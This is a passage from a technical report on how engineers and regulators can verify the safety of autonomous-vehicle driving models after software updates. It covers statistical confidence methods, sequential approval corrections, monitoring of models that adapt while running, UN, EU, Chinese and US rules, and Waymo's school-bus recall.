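The most recent example keeps the software fixed and changes the driving conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (August 2026) consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and must now drive there in summer. They want to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. For each season, they start with 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. They also assume 90% confidence that the car does no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of scenarios in summer and 14% in winter.

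According to the paper, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence is 0.844 without winter evidence and only 0.899 with 1,000 winter scenarios. More winter scenarios add little, because they can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

Even these figures look too high. The method is supposed to report the lowest confidence compatible with the stated beliefs, so a single compatible prior with a lower result is enough to contradict them. One such prior is:

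- the car just meets the one-in-10,000 goal in both seasons (probability 0.7);
- it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in both seasons (0.1);
- it never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer (0.1);
- it fails in every winter scenario but just meets the goal in summer (0.1).

With 200 clean summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of about 0.83 without winter evidence and 0.85 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The winter record would therefore raise the guaranteed confidence to at most 0.85.

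Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but the mathematics is much the same whether the driving environment or the software has changed. For an update, the 90% would have to come from evidence about the old and new models instead of weather and traffic statistics.

### When more old evidence lowers confidence

A longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. An extremely long record suggests that the old version is almost perfect. Of the three possibilities in the software example, that favours the one in which the new version is too dangerous. For a similar example with w = 0.95, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) calculate in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that after about 530 million clean miles with the old version, each further clean mile lowers confidence in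 the new one.

This follows from how weak the belief is, although it sounds absurd. Someone who is 95% sure that the new version is no worse overall can be less sure of it if the old version turns out to be superb, because a superb version is hard to match.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The new version must be no worse with probability w however safe the old one was. As the clean record of the old version grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new version then approaches

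w·(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [ w·(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − w)·(1 − p)ⁿ ],

where n is the number of clean miles with the new version. Before the first new mile, this equals w. With w = 0.99, the new version could in principle go on the road without further testing. With w = 0.8, it would still need about 144 million miles to reach 95%.

Whether the stronger assumption is reasonable depends on the update. It is reasonable when the update adds an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would also have failed. It can also be reasonable when the update repairs a known defect, if an analysis of both designs shows that the repaired one is safer. Retraining a whole driving policy gives no similar reason to make the assumption, since the new network may fail where the old one never did. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also caution that a change made to improve performance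 may not improve safety.

Salako and colleagues insist that engineers choose their assumption based only on the evidence available before testing. They call it unethical and dangerous to choose an assumption because it needs the least testing.

### Does the evidence transfer between learned models?

Under the strictest approach, a new version can't rely on its predecessor's record at all. Salako and colleagues report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past use only from an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too severe for a small change, which can make a system much less reliable but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant evidence, though it deserves somewhat less weight.

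That reply is less convincing for learned models, because retraining can change the response to every input, while a programmer who repairs one function usually leaves the rest of the code alone. In Guan and Li's tests, retraining the whole policy on its failures tripled the number of unsafe scenarios, but their more limited edit reduced it. This suggests that w should depend heavily on the kind of update.

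None of these papers measures how often retraining makes a driving model less safe, so values such as 0.99 and 0.8 are illustrations. Salako and colleagues suggest basing w on the history of similar changes, but that history must be long. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of updates make the car less safe, a manufacturer would need about 300 updates in a row that didn't make it less safe. At one update every three weeks, that would take 17 years. The manufacturer would also have to judge each update by more common events, such as hard braking, because it couldn't measure the rate of fatal crashes for each version.

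Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates, and they count further training or a changed decision threshold as significant. Applying the results across an update would require the kind of extended model described above.

Engineers can make a stronger case for a particular update by testing both versions on the same scenarios. If the new version passes 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from those the old one passed, they can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 of all the scenarios the old one passed. This test would have exposed the damage in Guan and Li's retrained policy almost at once, but it can't detect a rise in fatal crashes from one to two per 100 million miles. Freezing most of the network, or proving a limit on how far the commands can change, would further strengthen the case for the update.

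A modest amount of new testing can also greatly reduce the worst-case estimate of how often the new version fails. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, engineers are 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11%, because the 10% doubt allows for a system that fails every time. This falls to 0.5% after ten successful tests and to about 0.1% after 1,000. Further successful tests can't bring it below 0.1% unless the engineers can justify a stronger belief about the old system.

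Doubt also accumulates over a series of releases. If engineers are 99% sure that each of ten updates is no worse than the version before, then in the worst case they can be only 90% sure that the last version is no worse than the first. In the software example, reducing w from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the new driving required from 19 million to about 117 million miles. Miles driven with the versions in between should reduce this requirement, but the published theorems link only two versions and assume neither has had a failure.

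Manufacturers can collect some of the new miles after release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose putting a new system into limited use first and expanding as safe operation builds confidence, so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage. Frequent updates leave little time for this gradual expansion. If the new version ran on only 1% of the imaginary fleet of 22,000 vehicles, 19 million miles would take about 145 days, nearly seven times the interval between releases. Checking the safety record repeatedly also requires statistical corrections, which the next section covers.

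## Can safety be tracked statistically while updates continue?

A manufacturer that releases a new driving model every three weeks makes about 17 approval decisions a year. If an unsafe update has a 5% chance of passing the approval test, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same problem arises with a single version if engineers check its record every day and stop as soon as the results look good, because each check is another chance to get a lucky result.

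### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the updates. With 20 updates and a total permitted error of 5%, engineers test each update at 0.25%. The chance that any unsafe update passes is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Nobody knows in advance how many updates a driving model will need. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that modify themselves repeatedly. One of its schedules gives update number k an allowance of δ/[k(k + 1)], where δ is the total allowance. With δ = 5%, the first update gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many updates there are. A rejected update also uses up its allowance.

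Later updates therefore need more evidence. Suppose a new version's pass rate is 2 percentage points higher than the old one's, and engineers want a 90% chance of confirming this. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 59,000 scenes are enough for the first update and about 100,000 for the 17th. If the sample can't grow, good updates are more likely to fail. In one of their calculations, a test limited to 512 observations accepted a modest improvement 29% of the time at the 5% significance level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level left for the tenth update.

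Dividing the allowance can also help less than it seems to. In simulated series of 40 rounds, it cut the share of series with a mistaken approval from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were approvals of updates that made no difference, because testing each update at 5% had already stopped nearly all the harmful ones.

### Using the same test set again

These calculations assume fresh data for every decision, but developers are tempted to reuse a good test set, and they learn something about it from each result. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who exploits that knowledge. The first model was already the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and, whenever one was approved, made further changes in the same direction.

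When each change had to pass an ordinary test at the 10% level, at least one inferior model was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the accuracy score on the test set had risen by at least 0.02, while the true score had fallen by 0.025 on average. Corrected procedures limited bad approvals to the intended 10% of runs. Under these procedures, the developer learns only whether a change passed, and the correction accounts for every sequence of passes and failures that could have shaped the next proposal.

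A crude correction of this kind blocks many good updates. In a second simulation, with 15 mostly beneficial updates, the correction approved two on average. A procedure that passes an approved update's allowance on to later updates and accounts for the similarity between successive models approved five. Another procedure, which uses each update's similarity to a series of updates planned in advance, approved 5.5.

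Replaying the same library of difficult scenarios before every release and studying each failure in detail is a good way for engineers to find faults. But the approval decision needs a separate sample that the developers never see.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Engineers can keep the current policy unless a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance exceeds the current policy's performance. This rule, known as high-confidence policy improvement, dates from 2015. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a driving planner that learns by trial and error in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*.

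The candidate doesn't have to drive first. The method takes drives recorded under the current policy and gives each one a weight, which is the product over all time steps of

probability that the candidate takes the recorded action / probability that the current policy takes it.

The method gives more weight to drives that the candidate would be more likely to produce. It multiplies each drive's total reward by its weight and averages the results. It then resamples the drives many times to see how much the average varies, and calculates a lower bound from that variation.

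The weights can become extreme on long drives. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the current policy to take each recorded action, the weight is about 6 after 10 steps and about 9,100 after 50. A few drives then dominate the average, and the bound becomes very loose. The method also requires the current policy to vary its actions sometimes, because the effect of coasting can't be estimated from recordings in which the car always brakes.

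Hu and colleagues report a reward 44.7% higher than a standard learning algorithm's when another car suddenly cuts in, and 108.2% higher in emergency braking. Their method doesn't guarantee that each new policy is better than the last, although they call the improvement monotonic, because the resampling bound is approximate and the rule compares it with an estimate of the current policy's performance that has its own error. A higher total reward also doesn't necessarily mean fewer safety violations. To check a fixed criterion, engineers would need a reward that counts only violations, and they would still have to divide the error allowance among updates.

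*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a version that splits the data, using one sample to choose a candidate and another to test it.

Comparing two versions on the same inputs can take less data. If both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can change the error rate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to approve some updates without any labels. If the versions disagree on at most 0.5% of inputs, the error rate can't have risen by more than 0.5 percentage points. In tests on recorded data, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. For the remaining updates, people need to label only a sample of the disagreements.

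Counting disagreements between versions suits a classifier better than a planner. A planner chooses among thousands of similar paths, so two versions will often choose slightly different ones, and engineers would have to count only disagreements about whether the criterion is met. Without labels, they could rule out an increase of one violation per 10,000 scenes only if the versions disagreed on the criterion in no more than one scene per 10,000. A comparison on recorded drives also leaves out how traffic would have responded to the new plan.

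### How approved updates can add up to a decline

The system can get steadily worse even if every test gives the right answer. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A new drug is approved for being nearly as good as the last one, the next for being nearly as good as that one, and so on. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software that the manufacturer keeps updating.

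They judged each model by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, the next does the reverse, and later updates keep alternating. A model that starts at 80% on both measures goes to 77.5% sensitivity and 81.25% specificity, then to 78.75% on both. Every update is acceptable, but after eight of them both measures are down to 75%.

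In simulations, Feng, Emerson and Simon tried several approval policies on proposals like these, and on another series in which the proposals first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. The final sensitivity was:

| Approval policy | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
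| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error allowance | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed the gradual decline. Comparing it with the first version prevented the decline, but when the first version was poor, it let later updates undo most of the earlier gains. Only comparing with all approved versions did well in both series. P²-TTA's acceptance test, which compares each update only with the parameters just before it and has no error allowance, could allow the same kind of decline.

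The error allowance slows improvement. When every proposal was a large improvement, the policy with the allowance averaged a sensitivity of 75.3% over the whole period, compared with 77.1% for the policy based only on the latest version. To stop the allowance from running out, Feng, Emerson and Simon limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 decisions, rather than over the system's whole life. With a release every three weeks, that would permit about one bad approval every four years.

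Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove a similar result for language-model systems that rewrite their own prompts. If each update is compared with the version it replaces and may lose up to 1 percentage point, ten updates can lose 10 points. If each update is compared with the starting version instead, the total loss is at most 1 point plus twice the measurement error, however many updates there are. They apply the limit to each category of task separately, because an average can hide a loss in one category. In 13 of 30 runs without such a limit, some category fell too far at some point while the average rose. For a driving model, the categories could be cyclists, junctions and night driving.

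A fixed safety criterion is another stable reference point. If engineers test every release against the same maximum violation rate, the actual rate can rise toward that maximum over successive approvals, but those approvals can't raise the maximum.

All of this works only while the test data represent the conditions in which the model will run. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual error control assumes independent data from a distribution that never changes. In one of the medical simulations, the models' relative performance changed over time. The policy with the error allowance ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the first version would have given 77.3%. A driving model approved on summer data could fail in the same way in winter.

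### Bounds that allow repeated looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. It loses that guarantee if engineers recalculate it as data arrive and act when it first looks favourable. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measures the effect on a test of whether an update changes behaviour it was supposed to leave alone. When the ordinary bound was recalculated after every five samples, the test wrongly approved 33% of updates right at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. With a bound designed for continuous checking, it wrongly approved 0.05%.

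Such a bound is part of a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every observation. With a probability of at least 95%, all of the intervals contain the true value, so engineers can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary 95% confidence interval from the same data.

The method resembles betting. Suppose the criterion allows one violation per 10,000 scenes, and engineers want to notice a rise to two. They start with an imaginary capital of 1, double it after each violation, and multiply it by about 0.9999 after each clean scene. If the true rate is one per 10,000, each scene leaves the capital unchanged on average. A standard result called Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole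 life of the system. To get a confidence sequence, engineers run such a bet against every possible rate and keep the rates not yet ruled out.

### Tracking a model that adapts as it runs

A car that changes its parameters ten times a second can't collect thousands of scenes for each version. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, track the whole series of versions instead. If R_k is the expected error of version k on the data it meets, the running risk after t steps is

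(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t)/t.

The monitor calculates a lower bound L_t on this running risk from a confidence sequence, and an upper bound U on the original model's error from labelled data collected before release. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance.

If the true running risk has never exceeded the original error plus the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if L_t is too high at some point or U is too low. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these two errors. Schirmer and colleagues set these to 17.5% and 2.5%, for a total of 20%, which is high for a car. With a fixed safety criterion, engineers could compare L_t directly with the permitted rate and wouldn't need U.

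While the model is running, nobody supplies the correct answers, so the monitor can't count errors directly. It uses the model's uncertainty instead, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, and flags every answer whose uncertainty is above a threshold. For a simple count of errors,

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but not flagged.

The monitor observes only the share of answers flagged. It takes the share flagged but correct from the original labelled data and leaves out the share wrong but not flagged. This gives a valid lower bound on the error rate if, on average, the share flagged but correct in use is no larger than its original value plus the share wrong but not flagged in use.

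Suppose 10% of answers in the original data were flagged but correct, and the monitor now flags 40%. The monitor subtracts the first figure from the second and reports an error rate of at least 30%. If 15% of answers are now flagged but correct and 8% are wrong but not flagged, the true error rate is 33% and the bound holds. If instead 20% are flagged but correct and 2% are wrong but not flagged, the true rate is only 22% and the monitor overstates the risk. The missing labels are needed to determine which case applies.

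Adaptation can also make the model more confident without making it more accurate, and Centaur and P²-TTA might have this effect. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the uncertainty threshold after each update by running the new version on 1,000 labelled examples from the original data. A driving model that needs 45 ms per example would take 45 seconds to do this. Using 100 examples worked almost as well in their tests but would still take 4.5 seconds, so a car could reset the threshold only occasionally.

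They tested the monitor on image classifiers with four adaptation methods and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On photographs with the heaviest noise, it raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected a model that had adapted so badly that it gave every image the same label.

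Uncertainty was not always a good substitute for labels. With two methods that adapt only the last layer, the bound became so loose that the alarm failed even under heavy noise. Measuring the distance to typical examples of each class instead gave a tighter bound. The assumption about flagged answers held in most tests, though not always at the start. None of the tests involved driving, where the output is a path and a mistake changes the model's next input.

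### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed or late ones, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the model is safe. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection is worse than a false alarm. To show that the violation rate is below one in 10,000, engineers need an upper bound on the rate. Even with no violations, that takes about 30,000 scenes by the failure-free formula from the previous section.

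The running risk is also an average over all versions so far, so it can stay low even when the current version's risk is high. Suppose a car violates a rule in 1% of its first 10,000 scenes, and then an update raises the rate to 5%. If the alarm threshold is 2%, the running risk doesn't reach it for another 3,333 scenes, even with perfect measurement. Earlier versions can also cause an alarm after the current one has recovered.

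Successive driving frames are also far from independent. If a car is following too closely in one frame, it will almost certainly still be too close a tenth of a second later. In the betting example, five violations in a row multiply the capital by 32, so half a second of following too closely could set off the alarm by itself. Engineers can reduce the problem by counting whole scenes or separate events, as they can with monitor interventions, but scenes from the same snowstorm are still related.

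*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) covers some kinds of dependence between observations. Its monitors compare observations with a model whose predictions may depend on everything seen so far. They limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm for any process that fits the model. For driving, engineers would first need a credible model of how one scene leads to the next.

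### How long detection takes

The betting example also shows how slow detection can be. Suppose the true rate is now two violations per 10,000 independent scenes. In 10,000 scenes, the capital typically doubles twice, and the clean scenes shrink it to about 37%, so overall it grows by a factor of about 1.47. To find the average detection time, divide the logarithm of the alarm level by the average growth in the logarithm of the capital per scene:

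ln(20) / [0.0002·ln(2) + 0.9998·ln(0.9998/0.9999)] ≈ 77,500 scenes.

By then, the car has had about 15 or 16 violations, twice as many as the criterion allows. The true average is higher by at most 18,000 scenes, because the capital usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it exactly.

This test is designed for exactly that rise and starts when the rate changes. If the car first drives 100,000 scenes at the permitted rate, the capital typically shrinks to about 0.05, and detecting the later rise takes about 157,000 scenes. Engineers could restart the bet at regular intervals, but they would have to give each restart its own share of the false-alarm allowance.

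If a car meets one independent scene a minute, it needs 54 days of continuous driving to meet 77,500 scenes. At ten updates a second, its model would go through more than 46 million versions in that time. A fleet of 1,000 cars running the same release would meet as many scenes in about 78 minutes. When each car adapts by itself, pooling the data tests the update method across the fleet, but the average can hide one car's bad parameters.

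Detecting a rise in the death rate would be slow even with a large fleet. If the rate were double the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, detecting it would take about 710 million miles on average, and about 15 people would have died by then.

### Near-misses and rule violations

Tracking more frequent events reveals a change much sooner. If a car breaks a particular rule in 1% of scenes, the same kind of test detects a doubling of that rate after about 765 scenes on average. Suitable events include near-misses, hard braking and interventions by a safety monitor.

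How useful near-misses are for tracking safety depends on how often they lead to crashes, and an update can change that. Suppose the old version has 100 near-misses per million miles and one crash for every 1,000 near-misses. The new version has only 50 near-misses per million miles but one crash for every 300, perhaps because it detects hazards later and has less room to recover. Near-misses have halved, but crashes have risen from 0.10 to about 0.17 per million miles, which engineers can't discover by counting near-misses alone.

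The link is probably strongest when the signal and the crash have the same physical cause. Following too closely leads to a rear-end collision if the front car brakes hard enough, so more frequent violations of the minimum gap should mean more of these collisions, as long as other drivers behave as before. But a simple count leaves out the size of each violation. If the required gap is 40 m, a car 1 m too close is in far less danger than one 30 m too close. As with monitor interventions, the count also leaves out road users whom the car fails to detect, unless a separate sensor records them.

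None of the monitoring studies above measured how well near-misses predict crashes after a driving model changes. Manufacturers could first test this on minor collisions, which are common enough to compare between releases. If releases with more near-misses of a certain kind also have more minor collisions of that kind, near-misses are useful for tracking minor collisions. Using them to track deaths requires a further assumption, because a change that prevents many low-speed bumps may not prevent a rare failure at motorway speed.

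## What do regulators and standards require when a driving model changes?

Under most of the rules described here, an approval applies to a particular software version, and the manufacturer must judge whether an update affects that approval and provide new evidence if it does. None of the rules specifies how to check a new set of parameters. In the European Union, Japan and many other places, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes when it finds a defect.

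### UN Regulation 156

Many countries base their vehicle approvals on regulations written at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, explains that the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects an existing approval or requires it to be extended. This applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent wirelessly.

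The regulation also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X stands for the regulation under which the authority approved the system. The manufacturer must change this number when an update leads to an extended or new approval. A manufacturer that concludes that retraining doesn't affect the approval can therefore use the same number for θ and θ'. It must still record which software versions each number covers. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* recommends a unique number for every version, which would make parameter changes easier to trace.

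A vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails. This requirement covers failed installations, but not a model that installs correctly and then brakes too late for cyclists. Regulation 156 sets no criterion for how well a model drives.

### The numbers in the EU rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles, comes closest to a fixed safety criterion. A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which is a tenth of the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate for human drivers and 100 times the rate they propose as a target for machines. The limit is only indicative, because manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and may use another measure if they can justify it.

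The failure-free formula requires about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit. Until 2026, manufacturers of driverless vehicles relied on a scheme that allowed at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need 2.3 years to accumulate those hours, so nobody could show by driving alone that each release met the limit.

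The requirements for particular situations are much easier to test. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v_rel is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is its reaction time and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 s. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in.

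The regulation fixes ρ, so a model that reacts more slowly isn't allowed a larger gap. If an update raises the real reaction time to 0.3 s, the car needs 1.84 s. If a vehicle then cuts in at 1.7 s, the car hits it at a relative speed of about 5 m/s. The updated car fails the criterion even if the new model plans better paths.

Other requirements cover pedestrians and cyclists. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Manufacturers may use parameters other than those listed, but they must document their assumptions, show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and support this with data from use.

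The authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument, makes spot checks, and tests selected functions on a track and on the road. Simulation can add to the required physical tests but can't replace them. The manufacturer also needs a safety management certificate, which lasts at most three years.

When a software change alters a unit's function in a way relevant to the regulation, the identification must change too. Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general vehicle-approval law, the authority then extends the approval if the change requires new inspections or tests. Much is left to judgement after retraining, because there is no fixed list of tests to repeat and retraining may not add any function that an engineer would list.

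*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed the 1,500-vehicle limit to be lifted, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system has to detect. That choice affects how much the rule protects a small child or someone lying on the ground.

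### UN Regulation 185 and the safety case

The UN's new regulation on automated driving, still a draft in early December 2026, relies less on numbers. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a parallel text for countries under a different agreement, including the United States. UN News (2026) reported its adoption in June. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country still has to bring it into national law through its own process.

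Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires systems to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no explicit performance metrics for these requirements. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe a framework that relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

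A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. After an update, engineers have to find every claim whose evidence depended on θ. Suppose one claim is that the car never runs into the vehicle ahead. Its evidence is a proved monitor, a measured limit on distance errors and an estimate of how often other drivers brake harder than the monitor assumes. The proof still holds after engineers retrain the planner, but they have to measure the distance errors again if they retrain the perception layers. Either change can alter how other drivers respond to the car, so engineers also need to recheck the braking estimate in both cases.

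This is a sensible way to decide what to recheck, but it works only if engineers recorded the dependencies correctly. It also lets two manufacturers reach different conclusions about similar updates.

Monitoring vehicles in use may eventually add more numerical measures to the regulation. The European Commission has proposed safety indicators to the UN group and tested them on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither score shows whether the indicator would work as well after the driving model is updated.

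### May a car learn after approval?

The EU rules don't explicitly forbid a driving model from changing while the car is in use. They require manufacturers to document the data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented", so the drafters evidently considered the possibility. But they also require the record of every collision or emergency manoeuvre to show which software was present, so a car that adapts between camera frames would need a way to identify thousands of short-lived versions.

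A manufacturer could argue that the approved software is the update method and the changing parameters are just data. It would then have to show that every set of parameters the method could produce meets the requirements. A certified parameter region would be suitable evidence if anyone could compute a useful one for a driving model. P²-TTA's clipping range would not be suitable evidence because the range itself moves.

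A UN document on artificial intelligence in vehicles is stricter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally in the field, and retraining creates a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again, then released as a controlled update under Regulation 156. This describes how manufacturers are expected to work and is not itself a legal ban on learning in the field.

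The question may come up again soon, because the UN group's work list for its next phase includes "software parameter adaptation", thresholds for system updates, and driving systems that consist of a single network. Parameter adaptation could mean learning on the road or just using different settings in different countries. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. GlobalAutoRegs records a common view that the existing framework generally applies to single-network systems and that they should not be a special case, although Japan wants to look further into explaining their decisions after accidents.

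### China's control over updates

In China, a 2022 notice requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before sending them. The ministry must also approve any update that affects automated driving at Level 3 or above. Level 3 systems need a person ready to take over when prompted, while Level 4 systems need no human help within their permitted conditions. A February 2025 notice tightened these controls and barred manufacturers from using updates to hide defects. If an update repairs a safety defect, the recall rules apply.

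China has also published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721:2026. It takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027 and for all types a year later. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop safely at the roadside, unless a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. An update that made the car always stop in a traffic lane would break this rule.

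### What the standards add

Three industry standards deal with learned components more directly, though none sets a maximum failure rate.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough, even though nothing has broken, as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers choose acceptance criteria, look for situations that could trigger such failures, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. When they modify a function to reduce the risk, they have to evaluate it again.

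ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence. It treats training data as part of the design, with its own requirements and checks, and calls for an argument that the trained model meets its safety requirements. New training data can therefore undermine the old argument even if the code is unchanged.

UL 4600, a standard for safety cases, calls for developers to analyse the effects of a change, update the safety argument, and monitor indicators that could show that an assumption is wrong. It does not prescribe a pass threshold, so a developer can follow it carefully and still choose a weak one.

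| Rule or standard | Numerical limit on driving | Safety argument | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | None | Not for driving performance | Manufacturer assesses each update |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | No overall limit | Required | Mainly the manufacturer, with outside assessment |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes for listed situations; indicative for deaths | Required | Manufacturer and authority |
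| China's update notices | None | Not the main requirement | Manufacturer tests; ministry approves some updates |
| US federal rules | None for automated driving ability | Not required | Manufacturer |
| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer sets it | Required | Manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Required | Manufacturer |
| UL 4600 | None | Required | Manufacturer |

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's procedure is one example of how manufacturers use this freedom. The company freezes a version of its software as a release candidate and assesses the remaining risk against the twelve acceptance criteria in *Safe to Deploy*, which cover engineering hazards and cybersecurity as well as driving behaviour. Waymo's own staff review the evidence and decide whether to approve the candidate.

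Some of the evidence comes from staged and simulated conflicts with other road users. Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. In results published in 2022, that model would have avoided 62.5% of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes, and Waymo's system 75%. This comparison is one way to make "competent and careful" testable. Using a fixed driver model also avoids the gradual decline that can occur when each release is compared only with the previous one.

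The weakness is that Waymo designs the tests, runs them and makes the decision. Outsiders can examine the published method, but they can't use it to check how narrowly a particular release passed.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, no federal authority has to approve a new release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards measures how well an automated system drives. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and carry out a recall, which may consist entirely of a software update.

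In Waymo's December 2025 recall, for example, the criterion was the traffic law requiring drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its red lights and stop arm. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past.

A video from Atlanta made the problem public in September 2025, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by late November using cameras on its buses. Five of them happened that month, after Waymo said it had changed its software to deal with the problem.

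Waymo finished installing the recall software on 17 November, before it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. NHTSA doesn't test and approve such a repair before the cars receive it, so Waymo was the first to judge that it worked. The bus cameras then provided an independent check, and the district reported more violations after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

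The repair was not easy to verify, even though the rule was clear. By the failure-free formula, engineers need about 300 independent encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a new version breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of encounters. Road tests during the school holidays would include hardly any encounters with school buses, so engineers have to stage or simulate them, and the simulations must reproduce whatever caused the real system to break the rule.

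The update also couldn't alter the bus cameras, so they could record violations that Waymo's own logs might have missed if the model failed to recognise the bus's signals.

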